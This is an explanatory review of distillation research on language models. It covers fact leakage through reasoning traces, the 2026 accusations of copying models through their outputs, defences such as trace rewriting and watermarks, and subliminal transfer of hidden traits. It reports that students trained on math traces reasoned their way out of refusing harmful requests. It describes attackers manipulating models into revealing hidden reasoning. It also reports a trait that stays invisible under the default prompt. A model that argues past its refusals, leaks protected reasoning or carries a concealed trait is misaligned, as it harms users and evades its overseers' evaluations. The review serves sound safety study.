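One test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had never seen. At first it answered none of the questions correctly. Training on the articles themselves raised its accuracy on direct questions to only 9%, while ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers raised it to 80% and self-distillation to 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, ordinary fine-tuning reached 80% and self-distillation 98%.

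Two details mostly resolve the contradiction. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but report that forward KL, the direction that taught facts in the table experiments, worked best in practice. Their teacher also had the material in its prompt, so it would have given the facts high probability. On-policy distillation can therefore teach facts well, and a developer who wants to prevent this has to check what the teacher's prompt contains as well as what the teacher learned in training.

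The same method worked poorly for turning a model that doesn't write reasoning traces into one that does. Small models also gained little from it, because they made poor use of the material in the prompt.

### What a student learns from reasoning traces

Developers often pass on reasoning by training a student on the teacher's traces, which amounts to forward KL and so could teach facts as well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how much the facts in the traces matter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces for mathematics problems, written by another model, and damaged the traces in various ways. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

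| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps removed, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
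| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Student models learned nearly as much from reasoning traces full of wrong numbers as from correct ones. Shuffling the steps removed all of the benefit. Students trained on shuffled traces wrote long responses with many uses of "wait" and "alternatively", but over 92% of these responses began by reconsidering something before any reasoning had been given.

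Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters and its content has minimal impact. The first claim is well supported, but the second is slightly overstated. A trace with a wrong final answer may still be mostly correct mathematics, and one with random digits still has its words and algebra. When they replaced every digit, the student was useless. The differences of two or three points between milder corruptions are also hard to interpret, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems.

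Some coherent structures are more useful than others. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that students did better on new benchmarks after the researchers removed the traces that most often jumped to a different approach. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Scaffolding*, try to teach structure directly. They label each step in a trace with one of seven roles, such as a contrast or a conclusion, and train the student to predict the next role as well as the text. They report better accuracy than with ordinary training on traces.

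A student can learn from such damaged traces only if it already knows the mathematics. The Qwen student could already solve many of these problems before training. After training on about 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, it did about as well as it had previously done when given 2 to 16 attempts and scored on the best one. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems on one hard benchmark even with eight attempts, improved only slightly.

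### From mathematics to other subjects

If a model mainly learns a way of working from traces, training on mathematics traces should also help in subjects they don't cover. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that it helped in some and did harm in others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics traces from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Its scores rose from 42.6% to 55.9% on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions, and from 10.7% to 68.6% on a planning test. Its scores fell from 37.6% to 34.8% on medical questions, from 29.7% to 21.9% on programming, and from 69.2% to 42.3% on following instructions. Reinforcement learning on the same problems caused none of these losses.

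Much of the harm may have come from stopping training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics traces. After one pass through the data, they saw a similar pattern, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they continued for eight passes, the scores in other subjects recovered and rose above their starting level. Responses first grew very long, then shortened as the student improved.

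They also trained the model on traces for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Solving it takes trial and error, backtracking, and checking, but no knowledge beyond arithmetic. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test that draws heavily on knowledge. The scores below are percentages.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
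|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics traces | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| The same solutions without the traces | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 69.1 |
| Countdown traces | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 65.4 |

The Countdown puzzle is the closest thing here to reasoning without content. Training on its traces produced 53% of the gain that mathematics traces produced on AIME, 46% on GPQA, 36% on programming and 29% on MMLU-Pro. The puzzle can't have taught the student any science, so the student must have made better use of science it already knew. The student may also have already had some of the reasoning ability in latent form.

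The benefit depends heavily on the student. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained only about two points on GPQA from Countdown. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, hardly improved at mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or nothing even from mathematics traces and mostly learned to write longer answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough prior knowledge to reuse a general procedure on other tasks.

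*X-Reasoner* (2025) reports that training a model on text-only reasoning traces improved its results in other subjects and with inputs other than text.

Medicine is a good test of whether missing facts limit a model that reasons well. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, a plain one and a version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with a focus on mathematics and programming. After the same fine-tuning on medical data, the plain model scored 52.79% on five medical benchmarks and the distilled model scored 38.07%.

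The researchers then scored the models' knowledge and reasoning separately. For knowledge, they had GPT-4o check the factual claim in each step against medical textbooks. For reasoning, they measured how much each step reduced another model's uncertainty about the correct answer. The distilled model got 56.49% of its facts right, compared with 63.40% for the plain model, but its reasoning score was only about 4% lower. Its main problem was apparently weaker medical knowledge.

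DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen already specialized in mathematics, so the model may have had less medical knowledge even before distillation. The result therefore doesn't show that distillation removed that knowledge.

A model can also be limited by its reasoning rather than by a lack of facts. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large general models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better on medical questions that mostly require knowledge than on those that mostly require reasoning. A large model that already has the facts may therefore need better reasoning, though a small one that fails at medicine may still need facts.

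Reasoning learned from harmless problems can also carry over to harmful requests. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, students trained on mathematics traces complied with harmful requests more often, while training on the same solutions without the traces had a much smaller effect. The students had learned to persist through obstacles, and they sometimes reasoned their way out of refusing, for example by deciding that an answer was for educational purposes. If a developer has only suppressed a dangerous capability in a student, teaching the student to reason may help bring the capability out.

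### Exact wording

A teacher can also reproduce some of its training text word for word, and a student might learn to do the same. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web passages, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter model using the same passages. They counted a passage as memorized if a model given its first 50 tokens produced the next 50 exactly.

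The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages. A small model trained on them in the ordinary way had memorized 0.17%, and the distilled student 0.07%. The difference was larger with OLMo-2, where the teacher had memorized 8.90%, the ordinary small model 0.40% and the student 0.09%.

Very little of what the student memorized came from the teacher's own memorization. In the Pythia experiment, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model hadn't, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. Nearly everything the student memorized was repetitive, predictable text that both the teacher and the ordinary small model had also memorized. Borkar and colleagues explain that ordinary training forces a small model to give the exact next token a high probability even when it can't predict it, while soft targets let it spread probability over several tokens.

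Training on text written by the teacher was riskier than training on soft targets. Both students memorized about the same number of passages overall, but the one trained on the teacher's text memorized 50 that only the teacher had memorized before, 2.7 times as many as the other student.

This is far less leakage than Behrens and Zdeborová found when they distilled random associations. But their teacher and student were the same size, and the student trained on many examples of one simple task.

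A student that can't recite a passage may still have learned something from it. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students can reveal which records their teacher was trained on, that the extent depends on the distillation method, and that this risk is separate from reciting the records. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) found that students can also reveal which private records were in the teacher's prompt during on-policy distillation. The student's loss on a fixed correct answer often didn't reveal which records the teacher had seen, but the probabilities the student gave to text it had newly written could.

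### Choosing a teacher, a loss and a transfer set

The safest way to pass on reasoning without a subject's facts is to use a teacher that hasn't learned them. In Tang and Yang's experiments with Qwen3-4B, students whose teacher had learned only trees scored 0.1% on the new tables, the same as before distillation, whichever loss was used.

If the only good teacher knows the subject, the best choice is probably reverse KL on text the student writes, with a transfer set of puzzles or of problems from unrelated subjects. Tang and Yang's prompts were direct questions about the new tables, which is close to the worst case for keeping facts out. Leaving the subject out of the transfer set should therefore reduce the leak further. Forward KL and teacher-written text are riskier wherever the teacher might mention the subject, although the results with damaged traces and Countdown show that traces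 can be useful without containing facts about the subject.

None of these choices removes facts that the student already has. All the students that learned to reason from puzzles or traces were pretrained models with broad knowledge, and on-policy distillation can't begin with a student that writes gibberish. A developer would therefore need to start with a student that had never learned the subject, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered text, and then add the reasoning. None of these studies tried that combination.

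Such a student would probably reason well about everything else, but it might also work out some of what it was missing. A model that reasons well and knows the neighbouring subjects can derive part of the chemistry or biology that a developer left out, although it could not recover the contents of a random table this way.

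## Copying a model through its outputs, and how owners try to stop it

Most of the strongest language models run on their owners' computers, and customers receive only text. A competitor can still train a student on that text, whether or not the owner agrees.

### What text alone can pass on

Customers can't see the teacher's full probabilities, so they can't do knowledge distillation in the strict sense, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. They could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but would need about a million samples to notice a token with a probability of one in a million. The information that taught Hinton's student to recognize a digit it had never seen is therefore mostly out of reach. So is on-policy distillation, because the teacher would have to score every token the student writes.

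An outsider can still collect the teacher's answers and reasoning traces and train the student to imitate them. The outsider can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student at least trains on its own text.

In an early study of this kind of copying, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the outputs rated the imitations as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of specific abilities, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better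 base models than from more imitation.

Base models are now much better, and many teacher models produce reasoning traces. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a strong student learned far more mathematics from solutions with traces than from the same solutions without them, while weaker students gained much less from the traces. Traces are therefore very valuable to a competitor that already has a good base model. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls step-by-step reasoning "the prize" and the most expensive capability to build.

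### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures for each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
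| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning over long tasks, use of software tools, programming, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers. It also says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to write out reasoning that would be useful for training. Anthropic identified the companies from technical records, such as IP addresses and request details, and sometimes other firms had seen the same activity. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax wanted the best available teacher.

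Google made a similar complaint at about the same time. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, one campaign sent Gemini over 100,000 requests.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

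The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly copied. For DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it can't have been used to train the original R1. It could have been used to train later versions, but the advisory doesn't distinguish them from the original.

OpenAI's accusation followed on September 30. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", OpenAI's term for the working that its models keep out of their final answers. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning in visible text, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users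 had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but has published no evidence for this.

### The replies

Moonshot responded publicly in July, after it released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its new architecture. The next day, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make K3.

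A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who objected that the US government had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's outputs, since nobody could pretrain such a large model in 15 days. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot only fine-tuned K3 on those outputs, because DeepSeek's student models needed only a short round of fine-tuning, and a company could add such a stage just before a release.

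The Chinese government rejected the September advisory. Its foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. They also noted that the advisory came without evidence.

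### Data taken and capability gained

Anthropic's counts are specific and are reasonable evidence that a lot of text left its systems, but they don't measure how much any student improved. To measure that, you would have to train the same student with and without the disputed text, and only the accused companies could do this for their own models. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models but gives no measurement. The agencies infer mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central.

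If all 16 million exchanges were as long as DeepSeek's average training example, they would total about 86 billion tokens. That is 0.6% of the text used to pretrain the largest Gemma 3 model, too little to replace pretraining, but about 20 times the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune its students. Even small amounts can matter. The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted in two days are close to the number of traces Li, Cao and colleagues used to substantially improve a 32-billion-parameter student. But nobody outside the companies knows how many of these exchanges ended up in a training set.

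Most independent observers think the effect is real but smaller than the accusations imply. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says that outputs from leading models are an efficient way to get a student started on reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation. Li reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 on other grounds but conceded that distillation alone couldn't explain its performance.

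These are judgements, not measurements, but the Chinese companies do have a strong motive to distill because they have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined.

The benefit of copying an American model also depends on which other teachers are available. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough that companies don't need Claude or GPT as teachers. If so, a company that lost access to Claude would lose only Claude's advantage over the best open teacher, which could be small for mathematics and larger for long programming tasks.

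### Hiding the reasoning

The companies try to detect and ban suspicious accounts, but the resellers replace them with new ones. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which makes access harder for honest users in those groups.

Owners can also make the text less useful for training, most simply by withholding the reasoning trace and showing only the finished response. Ren and colleagues' comparison suggests that this removes most of the value for a student model learning mathematics, but it also means ordinary users can't check how the model reached its answer. Showing a summary of the trace is a compromise, since readers can follow the general argument while a student gets few of the steps. The student probably still learns something from the summary, because it shows which approach worked.

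Hidden reasoning can also leak, as OpenAI found in July. It has fixed the bug involved, but says other companies' models have the same vulnerability.

### Rewriting the traces

An owner could instead show a trace that people can use but student models learn little from. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model to solve each problem normally and a second model to rewrite the trace without changing the answer.

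The researchers found the best instruction for the second model by trial and error. A language model proposed instructions, and they used each one to rewrite solutions to 100 problems. They then fine-tuned three small stand-in students on the rewritten solutions and measured how far the students' accuracy fell. After five rounds, the best instruction asked for dense, formal and technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

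The researchers tested it on other students. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and the scores are percentages of correct answers after training:

| Student and test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
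| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Ma and colleagues take the last column as confirmation that traces provide supervision that answers can't replace. That is probably true, but these scores exaggerate it. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve most problems like those in GSM8K if its prompt included a few worked examples, so a score of 6.1% means training on bare answers damaged an ability it had. The model presumably learned to answer without working through the problem. Training on the rewritten traces also seems to have made the model worse, rather than just failing to teach it.

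It's not clear why the rewriting works so well. When the researchers told the teacher itself to solve problems in the same obscure style, its traces taught students almost as well as normal ones. They conclude that the reasoning has to be good first and degraded afterwards. Another possibility is that the teacher mostly ignored the instruction about style.

The results are also surprising because Li, Cao and colleagues found that their student learned nearly as much from traces full of wrong digits as from correct ones. That student had 32 billion parameters, and small students have more trouble following difficult traces. Ma and colleagues found that rewriting also hurt students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the models in the 2026 accusations are far larger. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might have no difficulty with technical language.

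Rewriting only slightly reduces accuracy for ordinary users. The 7-billion-parameter teacher even improved on GSM8K, from 88.8% to 91.6%, but only because a 120-billion-parameter rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The owner of a leading model has no better model to do the rewriting. In the more realistic case, where teacher and rewriter both had 120 billion parameters, the teacher's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%, and a student's from 54.5% to 19.9%.

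The defence inconveniences users in other ways. They have to wait for a second model to process every trace, and then read deliberately obscure text. Another language model rated the rewritten traces only slightly less readable than the originals (3.73 versus 3.96 out of 5), but jargon may lower a language model's rating less than a person's. The defence also depends on stand-in students resembling the real one, and Ma and colleagues mainly tested it against ordinary fine-tuning.

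### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the teacher picks each token. The owner keeps a small stand-in student and estimates, for each possible next token, how much training on that token would harm it. The teacher then picks harmful tokens more often than it normally would:

$$p'(k) \;\propto\; p(k)\,\exp\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{\log q_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(k)-\log q_{\theta}(k)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

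Here $p(k)$ is the teacher's normal probability for token *k*, and $q_\theta(k)$ is the stand-in's probability with weights $\theta$. *g* is the direction in which changing the weights raises the stand-in's loss on test problems fastest, and $\varepsilon$ is a small step in that direction. If a token becomes more likely when the stand-in gets worse, training on that token tends to make the stand-in worse. The fraction measures this effect, and $\lambda$ sets how much it influences the teacher.

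Suppose two tokens are equally likely, the fraction is 1 for one and −1 for the other, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The teacher then picks the more harmful token 73% of the time. If both tokens are good ways to continue the sentence, the user loses nothing.

In practice, Ma and colleagues found that settings strong enough to harm students often made the teacher much less useful to its users, with unnatural or incoherent text and less accurate answers. Their language-model judge gave these traces 2.71 out of 5 overall, against 4.01 for the originals and 3.83 for the rewritten ones. DOGe, a related method that retrains the teacher's last layer for the same purpose, scored 2.40. As with rewriting, a real student may differ from the stand-in.

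An owner could limit the harm by altering only the responses to suspicious accounts, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. Most customers would then see normal text, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and might never find out why.

### Marks that reveal a copy

An owner can also mark the text so that a student trained on it becomes recognizable. One older method makes the teacher slightly favour a secret set of tokens, in the hope that the student will favour them too. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the method lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 71.2%, and the mark was undetectable in two of the three students.

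They instead had the rewriter insert an arbitrary statement, such as an equation setting a meaningless code equal to a number, into 10% of the traces. A student trained on these traces tends to complete the equation when given the code, while an unrelated model is unlikely to. With 20 test prompts, they detected the mark in 99% to 100% of trials, depending on the student, with false alarms in at most 2%. Five prompts were enough for two of the students, but detected the mark in the third only 55% of the time.

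The teacher's accuracy didn't suffer, but some users would find an irrelevant statement in the middle of a trace. Paraphrasing or filtering the traces didn't remove the mark and made the students worse at mathematics. In the tests, however, each student learned from a single teacher, and a company that mixes text from several models might dilute the mark. A mark like this could show whether a company trained on an owner's text, and would be better evidence than account records, but it wouldn't show how much the student learned from that text.

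## Traits and backdoors that pass to the student unseen

Anyone who reads the right line of a reasoning trace can see the marks that Ma and colleagues hid there. A teacher can also pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the basic experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made a teacher by giving the model a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, and had another language model look for numbers that might hint at cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining answers, without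 the prompt about cats. This training raised how often the model named the cat as its favourite animal from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six runs.

The effect extends beyond animals. After training on numbers from a teacher told to be a pirate, a student introduced itself as Captain Jack. Traits have also passed through code, paraphrased text and solutions to math problems.

### Why a shared start helps

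Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For any input *x*, let *J* be the matrix of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output is then roughly

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J\Delta_T$$

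If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step, with learning rate $\eta$, is

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's training did not change its output on *x*. The argument holds even if *x* is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

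Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's training raised both by 1, and raising the second makes the model favor cats more. On an input unrelated to cats, the output is the first weight plus a tenth of the second. A student starts from the teacher's original weights and trains to match the teacher's output on this input. Its first step raises the first weight by 1.1$\eta$ and the second by 0.11$\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the student favors cats slightly more than before.

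The theorem covers one small step and doesn't determine how far the student will get, or whether a particular trait will show in its behaviour. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. The algebra above doesn't apply to such models because their outputs differ for many reasons besides the teacher's training.

### What the numbers carry

One early explanation was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" would unavoidably raise the probability of certain unrelated numbers. A teacher that favoured owls would then write those numbers more often, and a student that learned to write them would come to favour owls too.

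Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and found that students still acquired the trait when the training data contained no entangled numbers. Shuffling the numbers across answers sharply reduced the transfer, even though each number appeared just as often. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement would not explain why a student never names the cat as its least favourite animal.

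Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes mainly through "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences, such as for cats or owls, would write different next tokens. These make up about 5% to 18% of positions. Students trained only on them still acquired the trait, while students trained only on the other positions acquired little or none of it. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the transfer, as did mixing text from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher that shared the same preference.

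However, number frequencies carry much of the trait in some small models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with one drawn at random according to those counts. With 160-million-parameter Pythia models, these artificial answers produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's real answers. With OLMo models of about a billion parameters, they produced only 5% to 36% as much, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

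### One direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how a preference for cats passes to a student trained only on numbers. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations (the intermediate results of its calculation), pushes its behaviour in some direction, such as towards talking about cats.

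The teacher's vector was the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, on the same inputs. The student's vector came from comparing the student's activations after training with those of the original model. As training went on, the student's vector pointed more and more in the same direction as the teacher's.

They then added and removed these vectors:

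- Adding the teacher's vector to the original model, without the cat prompt, produced numbers that taught students to prefer cats.
- Removing the vector from a teacher that still had the cat prompt produced numbers that taught students almost nothing about cats.
- Adding the student's vector to the original model made it prefer cats without any training.
- Undoing the change along this vector in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

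According to this account, the vector affects what the model writes about animals and also, in ways peculiar to that model, which numbers it writes. The filter removes only the text about animals. A copy of the same model can easily learn to predict the remaining numbers by shifting its activations in the same direction, and this shift also gives it the preference for cats.

The account also predicts which traits will pass to the student. Adding the teacher's vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the original model name the animal, and students didn't learn a preference for these animals from numbers either. Students could learn even a random vector from the outputs of a teacher that had it added, but they gained no recognizable trait from it.

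These experiments are good evidence that a single direction causes much of Qwen's preference for cats. Some of the preference remains unexplained, since adding the student's vector doesn't fully reproduce it and removing the vector doesn't fully eliminate it.

### Is it an artifact of the training method?

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA, which adds small matrices whose rank limits how many independent directions the weight change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent, which applies the same learning rate to every weight. They needed an optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's step separately,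 because otherwise a few very large gradients drowned out the weak signal.

Later experiments contradict the stronger versions of these claims. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that lower ranks need higher learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could still transfer a preference, but it took orders of magnitude more data than training at rank 2. Tang and colleagues also got transfer in a small Pythia model when training all the weights with plain gradient descent.

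LoRA and Adam make subliminal learning much easier but aren't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that anything favouring a simple change to the model strengthens the effect. A single shift towards cats is presumably simpler than thousands of separate adjustments to the numbers. Penalizing large weight changes made high-rank students acquire the trait about as strongly as rank-8 students, and adding new examples helped where repeating old ones didn't.

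Whether the student shows the trait can also depend on the wording of the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers, compared with 0.9% under the default prompt, which identifies it as Qwen. A developer who tested this student only with the default prompt would have missed the trait.

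### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues used this simpler setting to find which weights the teacher and student must share.

Their network turns an image into 256 internal numbers through two hidden layers. Two separate output layers then read these numbers. The class layer has ten outputs, one for each digit, and the auxiliary layer has outputs that mean nothing in particular. The experiment has three steps:

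1. The teacher learns to classify digits through its class layer. This changes its hidden layers, so its auxiliary outputs change too, although nobody trains them.
2. The student receives images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. It sees no digits, and its class layer gets no training.
3. The researchers show the student real digits and read the answers from its class layer.

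When teacher and student started from identical weights, the student's accuracy approached the teacher's as the number of auxiliary outputs grew. Brockers and colleagues then gave parts of the student new random weights before its training:

| Part with new random weights | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Learns less efficiently, but still learns with enough auxiliary outputs |
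| Auxiliary output layer | Learns very little |
| Class output layer | Stays at chance |

In the most favourable setting, the student started with random hidden layers, had 500 auxiliary outputs and trained on 5 million noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's class layer and the student's auxiliary layer, so that the two networks' output layers stayed the same. Over 20 runs, the student classified an average of 96.82% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.86% for the teacher.

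The algebra is simpler here than in the theorem. If *A* is the shared auxiliary layer, and $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the student's and teacher's internal numbers for some image, then matching the outputs means that

$$A z_S = A z_T$$

With 500 outputs and 256 internal numbers, this normally forces $z_S = z_T$, whatever weights the hidden layers started with. If the match also holds on real digits, the shared class layer can classify them as accurately from the student's numbers as from the teacher's. With fewer outputs than internal numbers, the student matches only part of what the teacher computes, which may still be enough for better-than-chance accuracy.

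The student's design didn't have to match the teacher's either. Students with one hidden layer more or fewer still learned, and so did a convolutional network. The convolutional network needed smooth, cloud-like noise because separate random pixels barely activated it. With up to 50 auxiliary outputs, these students were well below the teacher's accuracy. Students that were too narrow couldn't reproduce the teacher's function, and very wide ones memorized the noise.

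The results disprove the claim that the student and teacher must share all their starting weights, at least for this kind of network. Their output layers must still be compatible. Brockers and colleagues prove that a student with an unrelated, random class layer will on average do no better than guessing, even if it perfectly copies the teacher's internal numbers.

They didn't test language models, where one output layer produces every token. They suggest that the tokens in the training text might act as the auxiliary outputs and the tokens that express the trait as the class outputs. If so, a random start may protect a language model less than it protects these digit classifiers. A new language model's output layer is random at first, but training on ordinary text soon makes it reflect what each token means, whereas the digit student's class layer was never trained.

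The explanation based on steering vectors doesn't seem to cover this case. When Blank and colleagues let a digit-classifying student change only the constants added in each layer, which is equivalent to learning a steering vector, its accuracy stayed near 10%. Subliminal learning may therefore involve several mechanisms that produce similar results.

### Transfer between different language models

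Blank and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between Qwen and OLMo in either direction, or from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to four other sizes of the same model. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

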